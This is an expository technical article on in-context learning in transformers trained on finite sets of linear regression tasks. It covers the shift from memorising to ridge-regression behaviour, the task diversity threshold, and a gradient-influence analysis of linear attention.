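# How transformers trained on a finite set of tasks respond to tasks they were never trained on

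## The problem: training rewards recognising known tasks, yet some models solve new ones

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and predicts what comes next. Large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, on many example sequences, and afterwards the weights stay fixed. Even so, a language model can do a task that appears only in the prompt, the text a user gives it. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat* and then stops after *chien*. The model continues with *dog*. This ability to solve a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

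In the translation example, the model may have worked out a rule from the pairs, or the pairs may only have indicated which familiar task to perform, since French and English words surely appear side by side in its training text. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody has a list of the tasks in such a huge collection of text. Researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on artificial data, choosing every task themselves, and then test them on a task they left out.

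### Linear regression as the test case

Most of this work uses linear regression. A task is a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers. An input $x$ is another vector of $d$ numbers, and the output is

$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon, \qquad w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A prompt consists of $n$ worked examples and one open query, $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_{\text{query}})$, all generated with the same $w$. The number $n$ is the context length. The model never receives $w$ itself; it has to predict the query's output from the examples.

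Garg and colleagues gave such prompts to a GPT-2-type transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. Their tasks had 20 dimensions and no noise, so 20 examples determine $w$ exactly. With that many examples, least squares, the standard method of choosing the $w$ with the smallest sum of squared errors, makes no error. The transformer's squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40.

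In that experiment, almost every training prompt used a newly drawn $w$. In their 2023 paper *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead drew a finite set of $M$ tasks, $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, once. They generated every training prompt from one of these tasks, with new inputs and noise each time. These $M$ vectors are the training tasks, and any other vector is an unseen task.

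An unfamiliar prompt can contain either new examples of a training task or examples of an unseen task, and a model can excel at the first kind but fail completely at the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats generalisation across prompts and generalisation across tasks as different problems. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, calls in-context learning "retrieval-based" when the prompt comes from a training task and "true" when the task is new.

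### One set of weights for every task

Training lowers a loss, here the squared prediction error averaged over training tasks, inputs and noise:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_\theta(\text{prompt}) - y_{\text{query}})^2\big].$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $f_\theta$ for the function the network computes with them. (In practice, researchers also count the model's predictions after one example, after two, and so on, toward the loss.) Gradient descent repeats the small step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

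All tasks share the same $\theta$, so a step that improves the prediction on a prompt from $w^{(1)}$ also shifts the predictions on prompts from $w^{(2)}$ and from tasks absent from training. A later section covers this side effect, the gradient influence of one task on another.

It is easiest to follow in a simplified network. Transformers move information between positions by attention: each position adds to itself a weighted sum of vectors computed from the other positions, and a function called softmax makes those weights positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention leaves the softmax out. For a single layer of it, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, reduce the prediction to a short formula, which in slightly condensed notation reads

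$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top \, \Gamma \, \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big).$$

The bracket is a rough estimate of $w$. If the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches $w$ as the number of examples grows. The $d \times d$ matrix $\Gamma$ contains everything the layer has learned, and it determines how much of the estimate reaches the output in each direction. If $\Gamma$ sends some direction to zero, the part of the estimate in that direction has no effect on the output.

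*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that a linear attention layer with suitable weights computes exactly the result of one gradient descent step on the examples in the prompt. In the formula above, a step that starts from $w = 0$ corresponds to a $\Gamma$ that multiplies every direction by the same number. This calculation happens within a single prompt and doesn't change the transformer's weights. Below, "gradient descent" means the training process that sets those weights, unless the text says otherwise.

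### Four ways in which a task can be new

"Unseen" covers cases of very different difficulty, and some of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from mixing them.

The mildest kind of unseen task is a new draw from the distribution that supplied the training tasks. Even here, a model needs to do more than recall the nearest training task. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on 32 million random task vectors and calculated that using the best of these on a new task would still give an expected error of about 0.2. The transformer's error with 40 examples was below 0.001. A transformer trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors reached a similar error, although the best of those vectors would have given an error of about 0.5.

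A new task can also come from a region that the training tasks don't cover. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used task vectors of length one, which lie on the surface of a sphere. They drew the training tasks only from a cap around one pole, then tested on vectors from the rest of the sphere. Drawing more training tasks fills the cap more densely but never places one outside it, so adding tasks cannot turn this case into the previous one.

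A task can also lie outside the span of the training tasks, which is the set of all their weighted sums. In three dimensions, suppose the training tasks are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The task $(5,-3,0)$ is far from both but inside their span. The task $(0,0,1)$ is outside it, and its outputs depend on the third input coordinate, which never affected the output in any training prompt. A task can be outside the region covered in training and still be inside the span. For example, Goddard and colleagues' caps span the whole space however narrow they are, and so, with probability one, do $d$ or more random Gaussian vectors. Kwon and colleagues prove that their linear attention model can handle tasks inside the span even where the training distribution has no density, and that it errs on tasks with a component outside the span.

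Finally, the rule may be a kind of function that no vector $w$ describes. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on linear functions and tested it on quadratic functions and small neural networks. As the number of examples grew, its error approached that of a linear model fitted to the same examples. In other words, it kept doing linear regression on nonlinear data, and training it on a greater variety of linear tasks did not fix this.

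### The memorising and the generalising solution

Regression is a useful test case because the best possible predictor has an exact formula. For squared error, the best prediction is the average of all possible outputs, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt. That average depends on which tasks could have produced the prompt, and Raventós and colleagues derive the best predictor under each of two assumptions about those tasks.

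Suppose first that only the $M$ training tasks can occur, all equally often. The best estimate of the task is then

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\, w^{(m)}, \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w^{(m)}\!\cdot x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w^{(l)}\!\cdot x_i)^2\big)}.$$

The inner sum measures how badly training task $m$ fits the prompt's examples. The exponential turns a bad fit into a small likelihood, which is even smaller when the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is low, and the denominator makes the weights $p_m$ add up to one. The prediction is $\hat w_{\text{mem}} \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. This is the memorising solution, called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error) in the papers.

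Now suppose that any task may occur, with each component of $w$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best estimate becomes

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}.$$

Here $X$ is the table of inputs with one example per row, $\mathbf{y}$ is the column of their outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without the term $\sigma^2 I$, this would be ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, strongly when the examples are few or noisy and hardly at all when they are plentiful. This method is called ridge regression. It is the generalising solution here, and its formula contains none of the training tasks.

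A small example shows how much the two can differ. Take $d = 2$, noise variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and two training tasks, $w^{(1)} = (1,0)$ and $w^{(2)} = (0,1)$. The prompt comes from a third task, $(2,1)$, and contains the examples $x_1 = (1,0)$ with $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (0,1)$ with $y_2 = 1$, with both noise draws set to zero for simplicity. The query is $(1,2)$, so the true answer is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 4$.

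The first training task predicts outputs of 1 and 0 for the two examples, which gives a squared error of $1 + 1 = 2$. The second predicts 0 and 1, which gives a squared error of $4 + 0 = 4$. Dividing these errors by $2\sigma^2 = 0.5$ gives likelihoods proportional to $e^{-4}$ and $e^{-8}$, so the weights are 0.982 and 0.018. The memorising estimate is therefore $(0.982, 0.018)$, and its prediction is 1.02. For ridge regression, $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix, so the estimate is the outputs divided by 1.25. This gives $(1.6, 0.8)$ and a prediction of 3.2.

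| Task behind the prompt | Examples | True answer | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, a training task | 2 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| $(1,0)$, a training task | 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| $(2,1)$, unseen | 2 | 4 | 1.02 | 3.20 |
| $(2,1)$, unseen | 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 3.90 |

The rows with 20 examples repeat each of the two examples ten times. On the training task the memorising solution is better, most clearly when there are few examples, because it has only two candidates to choose between. On the unseen task it gives the same answers as if the prompt had come from $(1,0)$, and more examples only increase the weight it puts on that wrong task. Its estimate is always an average of training tasks, so here it always lies on the line segment between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The unseen task is in the span of the two training tasks but not on this segment, so the estimate cannot reach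 it.

### Why success on unseen tasks needs explaining

The training prompts all come from the $M$ training tasks, so the predictor with the lowest possible training loss is the memorising solution. How much worse any other predictor $f$ does follows from a standard property of squared error:

$$L(f) = L(f_{\text{mem}}) + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - f_{\text{mem}})^2\big],$$

with the average taken over training prompts. Every departure from the memorising solution on those prompts raises the loss, and ridge regression does depart from it. Going by the loss alone, better training should bring a model closer to a predictor that fails on new tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call generalisation in this setting "rather paradoxical".

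Raventós and colleagues nevertheless found that transformers trained on enough tasks came close to ridge regression on unseen ones, while their training loss stayed above the minimum that the memorising solution attains. The memorising solution also approaches ridge regression as the number of training tasks $M$ increases, because a very large set of Gaussian draws resembles the Gaussian distribution. But this does not explain the result, since the transformers approached ridge regression at far smaller $M$ than the memorising solution did, and at those values of $M$ they performed much better than it on unseen tasks.

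Part of the answer may be that the training loss barely constrains how the model answers these prompts. In the 20-example prompt from $(2,1)$, if the noise is taken as zero, every output lies at least two standard deviations from what $(1,0)$ predicts, and half lie four from what $(0,1)$ predicts. Training on those two tasks would practically never produce such a prompt, so a model could answer it in almost any way with almost no effect on its training loss. Where a prompt has probability zero under training, the training distribution does not determine the best answer. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) makes this point about instructions that training never paired with the task at hand. What the model does on such prompts depends on its architecture and on the path that training took. This explains why a model can do something other than memorise, but not why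 it would arrive at ridge regression or why it would have a higher loss on the training tasks themselves.

Inability to memorise is not a general explanation either. It does explain the behaviour of a single layer of linear attention, which predicts a weighted sum of the prompt's outputs and so cannot reproduce the exponentials in $p_m$. As Turnbull and Simon note, such models cannot express the memorising solution, which limits what we can learn from them about how it competes with the generalising one. Full transformers can come very close to the memorising solution, as Raventós and colleagues' models did when there were few training tasks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask why, if limited capacity did prevent memorisation, a model would settle on the predictor that matches the process that generated the tasks, out of all the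 imperfect predictors available to it. They also ask why some models learn that predictor first and lose it later in training.

The same behaviour appears outside regression. Wurgaft and colleagues also found transformers moving between a memorising and a generalising predictor when estimating the mix of balls in an urn and when classifying labelled items. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes the same two predictors for Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. Turnbull and Simon draw a parallel with image-generating diffusion models, which would only reproduce their training images if trained perfectly.

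Language models fit this setup only loosely. Their training text does not divide into a known list of tasks, so nobody can write down the memorising solution and compare a model with it. Their prompts can also contain much more than pairs of inputs and outputs. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) include instructions, role descriptions, explanations and time series among the things language models use to adapt. Linear regression represents none of these.

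## How many training tasks are needed

Raventós and colleagues ran the reference experiment on this question. Their tasks had 8 dimensions, each prompt held up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The main model was a GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers, 2 attention heads per layer and a width of 128, which means it represents each position in the prompt by a vector of 128 numbers. A standard run took 500,000 training steps with 256 prompts per step, or 128 million prompts. They kept this total fixed as they varied the number of training tasks $M$, so the number of prompts per task fell from 2 million at $M = 64$ to about 3,900 at $M = 32{,}768$.

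Every trained model was tested on fresh prompts from its training tasks and on prompts from new Gaussian tasks. The tests measured the model's error and the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of each of two solutions, the memorising solution and ridge regression.

With up to about $2^6 = 64$ training tasks, the model's error closely matched that of the memorising solution. Its error was close to the minimum on the training tasks but far above ridge regression's on new ones. With more training tasks, the model gradually moved from the memorising solution towards ridge regression.

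### Locating the threshold

These error curves move gradually from one solution to the other. To look for a threshold, Raventós and colleagues held $M$ fixed and gave the model more prompts per task by raising the batch size (the number of prompts per step) from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. One would expect this to bring the model closer to the memorising solution at every $M$, since that solution has the lowest training loss.

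Between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks, more data moved the model's predictions away from ridge regression. From $2^{15}$ tasks on, more data moved them closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new tasks. The curves for the different batch sizes therefore cross somewhere between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks. Raventós and colleagues call this crossing the task diversity threshold.

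Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same crossing. Models trained with batches of 128, 256 and 512 prompts also behaved identically when the number of steps was adjusted to keep the total number of prompts equal. So, at least within this range, the result depends on how many prompts the model receives per task, not on how training divides them into steps.

The threshold is where the effect of further training changes direction. Below it, training on more prompts from the same tasks can move a model away from ridge regression, which is the best possible predictor on new Gaussian tasks, and so increase its errors on them. A model below the threshold can still cope with new tasks to some extent, and one trained on $2^{13}$ tasks already handles them much better than the memorising solution does.

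### Has the model only blurred its memory of the training tasks?

A random new task may happen to lie close to a training task. Raventós and colleagues therefore also tested tasks on a path between two training tasks $w_i$ and $w_j$:

$$w_\alpha = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert + \lVert w_j\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha w_i + (1-\alpha)w_j}{\lVert \alpha w_i + (1-\alpha)w_j\rVert}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

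The second factor sets the direction and the first sets the length. Without this rescaling, tasks near the middle of the path would tend to be shorter than the training tasks, which would make a small error easier to achieve. With $2^5$ training tasks, the transformer's error matched that of the memorising solution all along the path. With $2^{10}$, it did better than the memorising solution in the middle but worse than ridge regression. With $2^{15}$, just above the threshold, it did as well as ridge regression even in the middle, where the memorising solution still failed.

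The model might still be memorising the training tasks, but imprecisely. A network that cannot store thousands of vectors exactly might store a blurred version of each, which would help it on tasks that lie in between. To test this, Raventós and colleagues built a smoothed memorising solution, which replaces each training task with a small Gaussian cloud centred on it. They chose the cloud width that gave the lowest error on new tasks, an advantage the transformer did not have. The transformer still had the lower error when trained on $2^{13}$ or more tasks. Uniform blurring therefore cannot explain its success in that range, though a more complicated form of imprecise memory might.

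### What moves the threshold

The threshold rises with the dimension of the tasks. Raventós and colleagues compared 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, with a context length of twice the dimension and enough noise to keep the ratio of signal to noise constant. For this they used a larger model, with 12 layers and a width of 256, because it had to be capable of ridge regression in 32 dimensions. The thresholds were roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$, so the number of tasks needed doubled whenever the dimension did. Three measurements on a grid of powers of two determine such a law only loosely. Still, the contrast with the memorising solution is large. At $2^{20}$ tasks, the transformer stayed about equally close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the memorising solution fell further behind as the dimension grew. (The spread of the tasks behaves differently from their number: Goddard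 and colleagues found that the width of the cap needed for generalisation hardly changed with dimension.)

The threshold also depends on model size, up to a point. For a small model with 4 layers and a width of 64, it fell between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, about an eighth of the main model's. Making this small model wider or deeper raised the threshold, but making the main model wider had no visible effect. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the main model already had enough capacity that its size no longer mattered. More capacity lets a model keep memorising at a larger number of tasks, so a bigger network needs more tasks before it generalises.

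Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell consistently. But the models above the threshold also ended up further from ridge regression, so they predicted unseen tasks less well. The result led the researchers to suspect that training exerts a similar implicit pressure even without weight decay. Turnbull and Simon instead point to the non-Gaussian statistics of the training tasks, an explanation that a later section covers.

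The threshold does not depend on the tasks being Gaussian. It again lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ when Raventós and colleagues drew the task components from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge regression is not optimal for these tasks, so they compared the models instead with a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of them.

In all these experiments, adding tasks reduced the data for each one, so either change could explain why the models moved away from memorising. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates the two changes in a different setting, where a group of rarer tasks shares a tenth of the training data. The model stopped retrieving known tasks when the number of rarer tasks grew and each one's share shrank, but it continued to retrieve them at every number tested, up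 to $2^8$, when each task kept its share. Widening the model from 32 to 512 delayed the change from about $2^5$ to about $2^{8.6}$ tasks but did not prevent it. The paper concludes that the shrinking data per task causes the transition and that the model's capacity affects where it occurs.

That conclusion does not carry over to regression unchanged. Raventós and colleagues trained their small model at a batch size of 512, for 500,000 steps in one set of runs and 2 million in another. A model with 1,024 tasks in the shorter run and one with 4,096 tasks in the longer run therefore both received 250,000 prompts per task. The 1,024-task model approached ridge regression and then turned back towards the memorising solution, while the 4,096-task model was still approaching ridge regression at the end. The runs differed in their learning-rate schedules, but the comparison suggests that the number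 of tasks matters even when the number of prompts per task is the same.

### Later experiments with much lower thresholds

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, repeated the experiment with the same dimension and context length and a similar number of training prompts. They halved the noise variance to 0.125 and used a transformer with only 2 layers but a width of 512. Models trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the memorising solution, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. Models trained on 182 or 256 tasks finished in between.

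| Experiment | Layers, width | Noise variance | Training prompts | Threshold (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, main model | 8, 128 | 0.25 | 128 to 512 million | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues, small model | 4, 64 | 0.25 | 128 million to 1 billion | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2, 512 | 0.125 | 154 million | 128 to 362 |

Part of the gap comes from the definition. Carroll and colleagues asked which solution a model resembled at the end of training, whereas Raventós and colleagues asked in which direction more data moved it. In Carroll and colleagues' runs with 362 to 724 tasks, the error on unseen tasks was lowest after 28,000 to 40,000 of the 150,000 steps. Only from 1,024 tasks on did the minimum come near the end. A test of whether further training still helps might therefore have put their threshold nearer 1,000. (Those early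 minima fall in the period when the learning rate was still rising, so the higher rate afterwards may also have played a part.)

Even a threshold of 1,000 tasks is far below 16,384. The shallower network is a plausible reason, since Raventós and colleagues found that adding depth to their small model raised its threshold. However, no experiment has varied depth, width and noise separately. Across Carroll and colleagues' four two-layer models, the threshold rose only slightly with model size.

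Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that a few hundred tasks could be enough. In 8 dimensions with a context length of 32, their transformers trained on 256 or 512 tasks still generalised after 100,000 steps.

The change of behaviour is therefore robust, but the number of training tasks at which it happens depends on the model, the amount of data and how the change is defined. None of these figures gives a target for training a language model, because nobody can count its training tasks.

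### What theory predicts

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, prove a bound for a single layer of linear attention. As in the formula given earlier, training has to find only the $d \times d$ matrix $\Gamma$. It does so by gradient descent on $M$ independent tasks, using one prompt from each. Apart from a term that depends on the starting point and dies away exponentially, the expected excess error is at most a constant times

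$$\operatorname{Var}(y)\,\frac{D_{\text{eff}}\,\log M}{M}.$$

Excess error here means error beyond that of the best possible $\Gamma$. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of entries of $\Gamma$ that training has to estimate. It is at most $d^2$, the total number of entries, and reaches $d^2$ when the inputs vary equally in every direction and $M$ is large. If the inputs vary in only $s$ of the $d$ directions, this maximum falls to about $s^2$. The number of tasks needed therefore depends on how many directions the inputs vary in, which can be far fewer than $d$.

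The best $\Gamma$ is not quite ridge regression. For standard normal inputs and tasks, the formula in Wu and colleagues reduces to multiplying the rough estimate of $w$ by a fixed number,

$$\frac{n}{n + 1 + d + \sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the context length in training. With $d = 8$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, this number is 0.63 for $n = 16$ and 0.87 for $n = 64$. A layer trained on prompts with 16 examples goes on multiplying by 0.63 when a prompt contains 64, although the longer prompt deserves more trust. Ridge regression adjusts to each prompt. Wu and colleagues prove that the layer's error matches that of ridge regression, up to constant factors, when the test prompts are about as long as the training prompts. The proof also assumes that the signal is not strong compared with the noise. In Raventós and colleagues' main experiment, the signal variance was 32 times the noise variance.

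Wu and colleagues' bound gives the number of tasks sufficient to estimate $\Gamma$, but no threshold between two competing solutions. They present it as consistent with Raventós and colleagues' observations, though it addresses a different question. Each of their tasks supplies only one prompt, so the model never gets the repeated exposure that makes memorising useful.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) treats the number of tasks and the number of prompts as separate quantities. It calculates the gap between a linear attention model's error on new tasks and its error on training tasks, when the dimension is large and the other quantities grow along with it: the context length and the number of tasks in proportion to $d$, and the number of prompts in proportion to $d^2$. If the context length and the number of prompts are then made very large relative to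 these scales, the gap becomes

$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} C\,(1 - M/d) & \text{if } M < d,\\ 0 & \text{if } M > d,\end{cases}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $M$. This is a sharp transition at as many tasks as dimensions. With shorter prompts or less data the corner is rounded, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $d/M$. The memorising solution, by contrast, needs a number of tasks exponential in $d$ to do well on new ones. The derivation is partly heuristic, but simulations agree with it closely.

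Taken at face value, this would put the transition for 8-dimensional tasks at 8 training tasks, where Raventós and colleagues' transformer was still firmly memorising. The two transitions differ because a single linear attention layer cannot memorise, so it generalises as soon as the training tasks provide enough information about the space of tasks. A full transformer can memorise, so it generalises only if training leads it to a solution that doesn't rely on memorising.

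The same paper also reports results for a small transformer with softmax attention, trained in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap nearly closed even before the number of tasks reached the dimension. But this model was only as wide as one input-output pair and was trained on a fixed set of $10d^2$ prompts (4,000 in 20 dimensions), so it probably had too little data or capacity to memorise the way Raventós and colleagues' model did.

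How a model learns can also affect whether it loses accuracy on the training tasks as it generalises better. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies targets that depend on the input through a single weighted sum, possibly followed by a nonlinear function. It compares a kernel learner, whose internal features stay fixed, with a feature learner, which adapts them. With 1.2 million training prompts in 24 dimensions, raising the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the accuracy gap between training and unseen tasks for both learners. The kernel learner improved on unseen tasks but became less accurate on the training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on unseen tasks.

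### What finite training runs can show

With any finite amount of data, a transformer shifts gradually from memorising the training tasks to ridge regression as the number of tasks grows. The sharp transition that Raventós and colleagues describe refers to the limit of infinitely many prompts per task. If more data pushes models below the threshold towards memorising and models above it towards ridge regression, the change should become steeper and, in the limit, turn into a jump. The training loss does not explain such a jump, because the memorising solution is optimal for every finite $M$. A threshold that persists under unlimited training would have to come from the limits of the network or from how gradient descent updates its weights.

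Perhaps the models above the threshold had simply not trained for long enough to turn back. Raventós and colleagues examined this in the small model by recording the step $t^*$ at which it came closest to ridge regression. For up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the turning point followed the law

$$t^* \propto M^{0.47},$$

so four times as many tasks delayed it by a factor of about 1.9. Above $2^{10}$ tasks no turning point appeared, even in runs of 2 million steps, and the model kept approaching ridge regression to the end. The law predicts that it should have turned back earlier. Eight times the standard amount of data also left the small model's threshold where it was.

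They found a related change in the weights. They averaged the weights of a small model trained on $M$ tasks with those of one trained on unlimited tasks. When $M$ was below $2^{13}$, the averaged network had a much higher training loss than either original model. With more tasks the increase was small, which suggests that the two models had learned similar solutions.

This is good evidence that training goes differently on the two sides of the threshold, over the range tested. It is weaker evidence about the limit. The law for $t^*$ was fitted to the smaller numbers of tasks, and the delay may not keep growing at the same rate. The learning rate also fell to zero by the end of each run, which would stop a model from changing even if it would otherwise have changed later. Carroll and colleagues kept theirs constant after the initial rise and still found a threshold, so the falling rate cannot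 be the whole explanation. But a threshold that rose by a few per cent with each doubling of the data would look fixed in all of these experiments, since they tested numbers of tasks at wide intervals and increased the data at most eightfold. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that models above the threshold would eventually memorise too, a dispute discussed in a later section.

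## What gradient descent does to an unseen task direction

An unseen task contributes no term to the training loss, so gradient descent can change the model's predictions on it only through the weights all tasks share. This effect has an exact formula for a single layer of linear attention.

### How a step on one task affects another

Suppose gradient descent takes a step on one training prompt $p'$ with correct output $y'$. If the loss is half the squared error (the half removes a factor of 2 from what follows), the step adds $\eta\,(y'-f_\theta(p'))\,\nabla f_\theta(p')$ to the weights. The gradient here is that of the prediction, not of the loss. On any other prompt $p$, the prediction then changes by approximately

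$$\Delta f_\theta(p) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla f_\theta(p),\, \nabla f_\theta(p')\big\rangle\,\big(y'-f_\theta(p')\big).$$

This change is the gradient influence of $p'$ on $p$. The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their weight-by-weight products. Researchers call this inner product the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights affect both predictions in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny change in the weights. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the corresponding formula for classifiers, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that for squared error the last factor equals the prediction error. The formula holds whether or not $p$ comes from a training task.

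In most networks the inner product itself changes as the weights move, so the formula holds only for small steps. Linear attention is simpler. With $x_q$ for the query and $c$ for the rough estimate of the task, the formula from the first section reads

$$\hat y = x_q^\top\,\Gamma\,c, \qquad c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

The derivative of $\hat y$ with respect to the entry of $\Gamma$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number in $x_q$ times the $j$-th number in $c$. For two prompts, the inner product of the gradients is therefore

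$$(x_q\cdot x_q')\,(c\cdot c').$$

The prediction is linear in $\Gamma$, so the influence formula is exact here for any step size. The order of the examples does not affect $c$, whereas the kernel methods that Turnbull and Simon study compare whole prompts as single long vectors.

The factor $c\cdot c'$ contains the information about the tasks. With standard normal inputs, $c$ equals $w$ on average, so for two independent prompts $c\cdot c'$ averages $w\cdot w'$, which is zero if the tasks are orthogonal.

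Single prompts can deviate a lot from the average. For two orthogonal tasks of length one in four dimensions, with 20 examples per prompt and noise variance 0.25, the product $c\cdot c'$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.38. For two prompts from the same task, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.50. So a step on one task will nearly always shift the prediction on a prompt from an orthogonal task, but the direction of the shift depends on chance.

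### How separate training tasks add up to a rule

Averaging over the training prompt's query shows what a step teaches the layer. The layer's estimate of the task behind prompt $p$ is $\Gamma c$, and a step on a prompt from $w'$ changes this estimate, on average over the query, by

$$\eta\,(c\cdot c')\,(w'-\Gamma c').$$

At the start of training, when $\Gamma=0$, each training task adds a multiple of itself to the estimate. On average, this multiple is proportional to the training task's overlap $w\cdot w'$ with the task that generated the prompt.

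In the three-dimensional example from the first section, the training tasks were $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the unseen task was $(5,-3,0)$. Their overlaps with the unseen task are 5 and $-3$. One step on each training task therefore changes the estimate for the unseen task by $\eta\,(5,0,0)+\eta\,(0,-3,0)=\eta\,(5,-3,0)$ on average, which points in the direction of the unseen task. The memorising solution cannot produce this estimate. For the task $(0,0,1)$, both overlaps are zero and the estimate does not change.

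Gradient influence also helps explain why linear attention cannot memorise. What the model learns from the task $(1,0,0)$ also applies to every other task with a component along that direction, in proportion to that component.

### The average update

To follow training beyond the first step, one needs the gradient averaged over all training prompts. The training tasks enter it only through their second-moment matrix,

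$$\Sigma=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M w^{(m)}w^{(m)\top}.$$

The average squared component of the training tasks along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top\Sigma u$. We call this the training variance of $u$ and write it as $s$. It is zero exactly when no training task has a component along $u$, that is, when $u$ is an unseen direction.

For a single prompt, the gradient of half the squared error with respect to $\Gamma$ is $(x_q^\top\Gamma c-y_q)\,x_q c^\top$. Averaging over a standard normal query turns this into $(\Gamma c-w)\,c^\top$. The part $wc^\top$ averages $ww^\top$, because $c$ averages $w$. The part $cc^\top$ takes more care, because $c$ also fluctuates around $w$. Multiplying out the sum in $c$ gives $n(n-1)$ products of two different examples, each with average $ww^\top$, and $n$ products of an example with itself, each with average $2ww^\top+(\lVert w\rVert^2+\sigma^2)I$. Dividing by $n^2$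 gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[cc^\top\mid w\big]=\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)ww^\top+\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2+\sigma^2}{n}\,I.$$

Averaging over the training tasks then yields the expected gradient:

$$\nabla L(\Gamma)=\Gamma\Big[\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\Sigma+\nu I\Big]-\Sigma,\qquad \nu=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the average squared length of the training tasks, and $\nu$ measures the random error in $c$ from using only $n$ examples.

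Kwon and colleagues derive the same expression without the $\sigma^2$ term, because they treat the outputs as noise-free. The omission doesn't affect their results, which concern infinitely long prompts, where $\nu$ is zero either way.

### The gain along a direction

Training stops where the gradient is zero. Along a principal direction of $\Sigma$ with training variance $s$, this happens when $\Gamma$ multiplies the estimate by

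$$g=\frac{s}{\big(1+\frac1n\big)s+\nu}.$$

This number is the gain. On average, the trained model reproduces that fraction of a task's component along the direction. When $s=1$ in all $d$ directions, the gain is $n/(n+1+d+\sigma^2)$, the multiplier from the previous section.

The formula matches the best weights that Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024) derived in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* for Gaussian tasks and inputs with arbitrary covariances. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) restate the result in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* with the $1/n$ scaling used here. Wu and colleagues show that with noisy outputs the loss is convex in $\Gamma$ with a single minimum, so gradient descent with small enough steps can only converge to that minimum.

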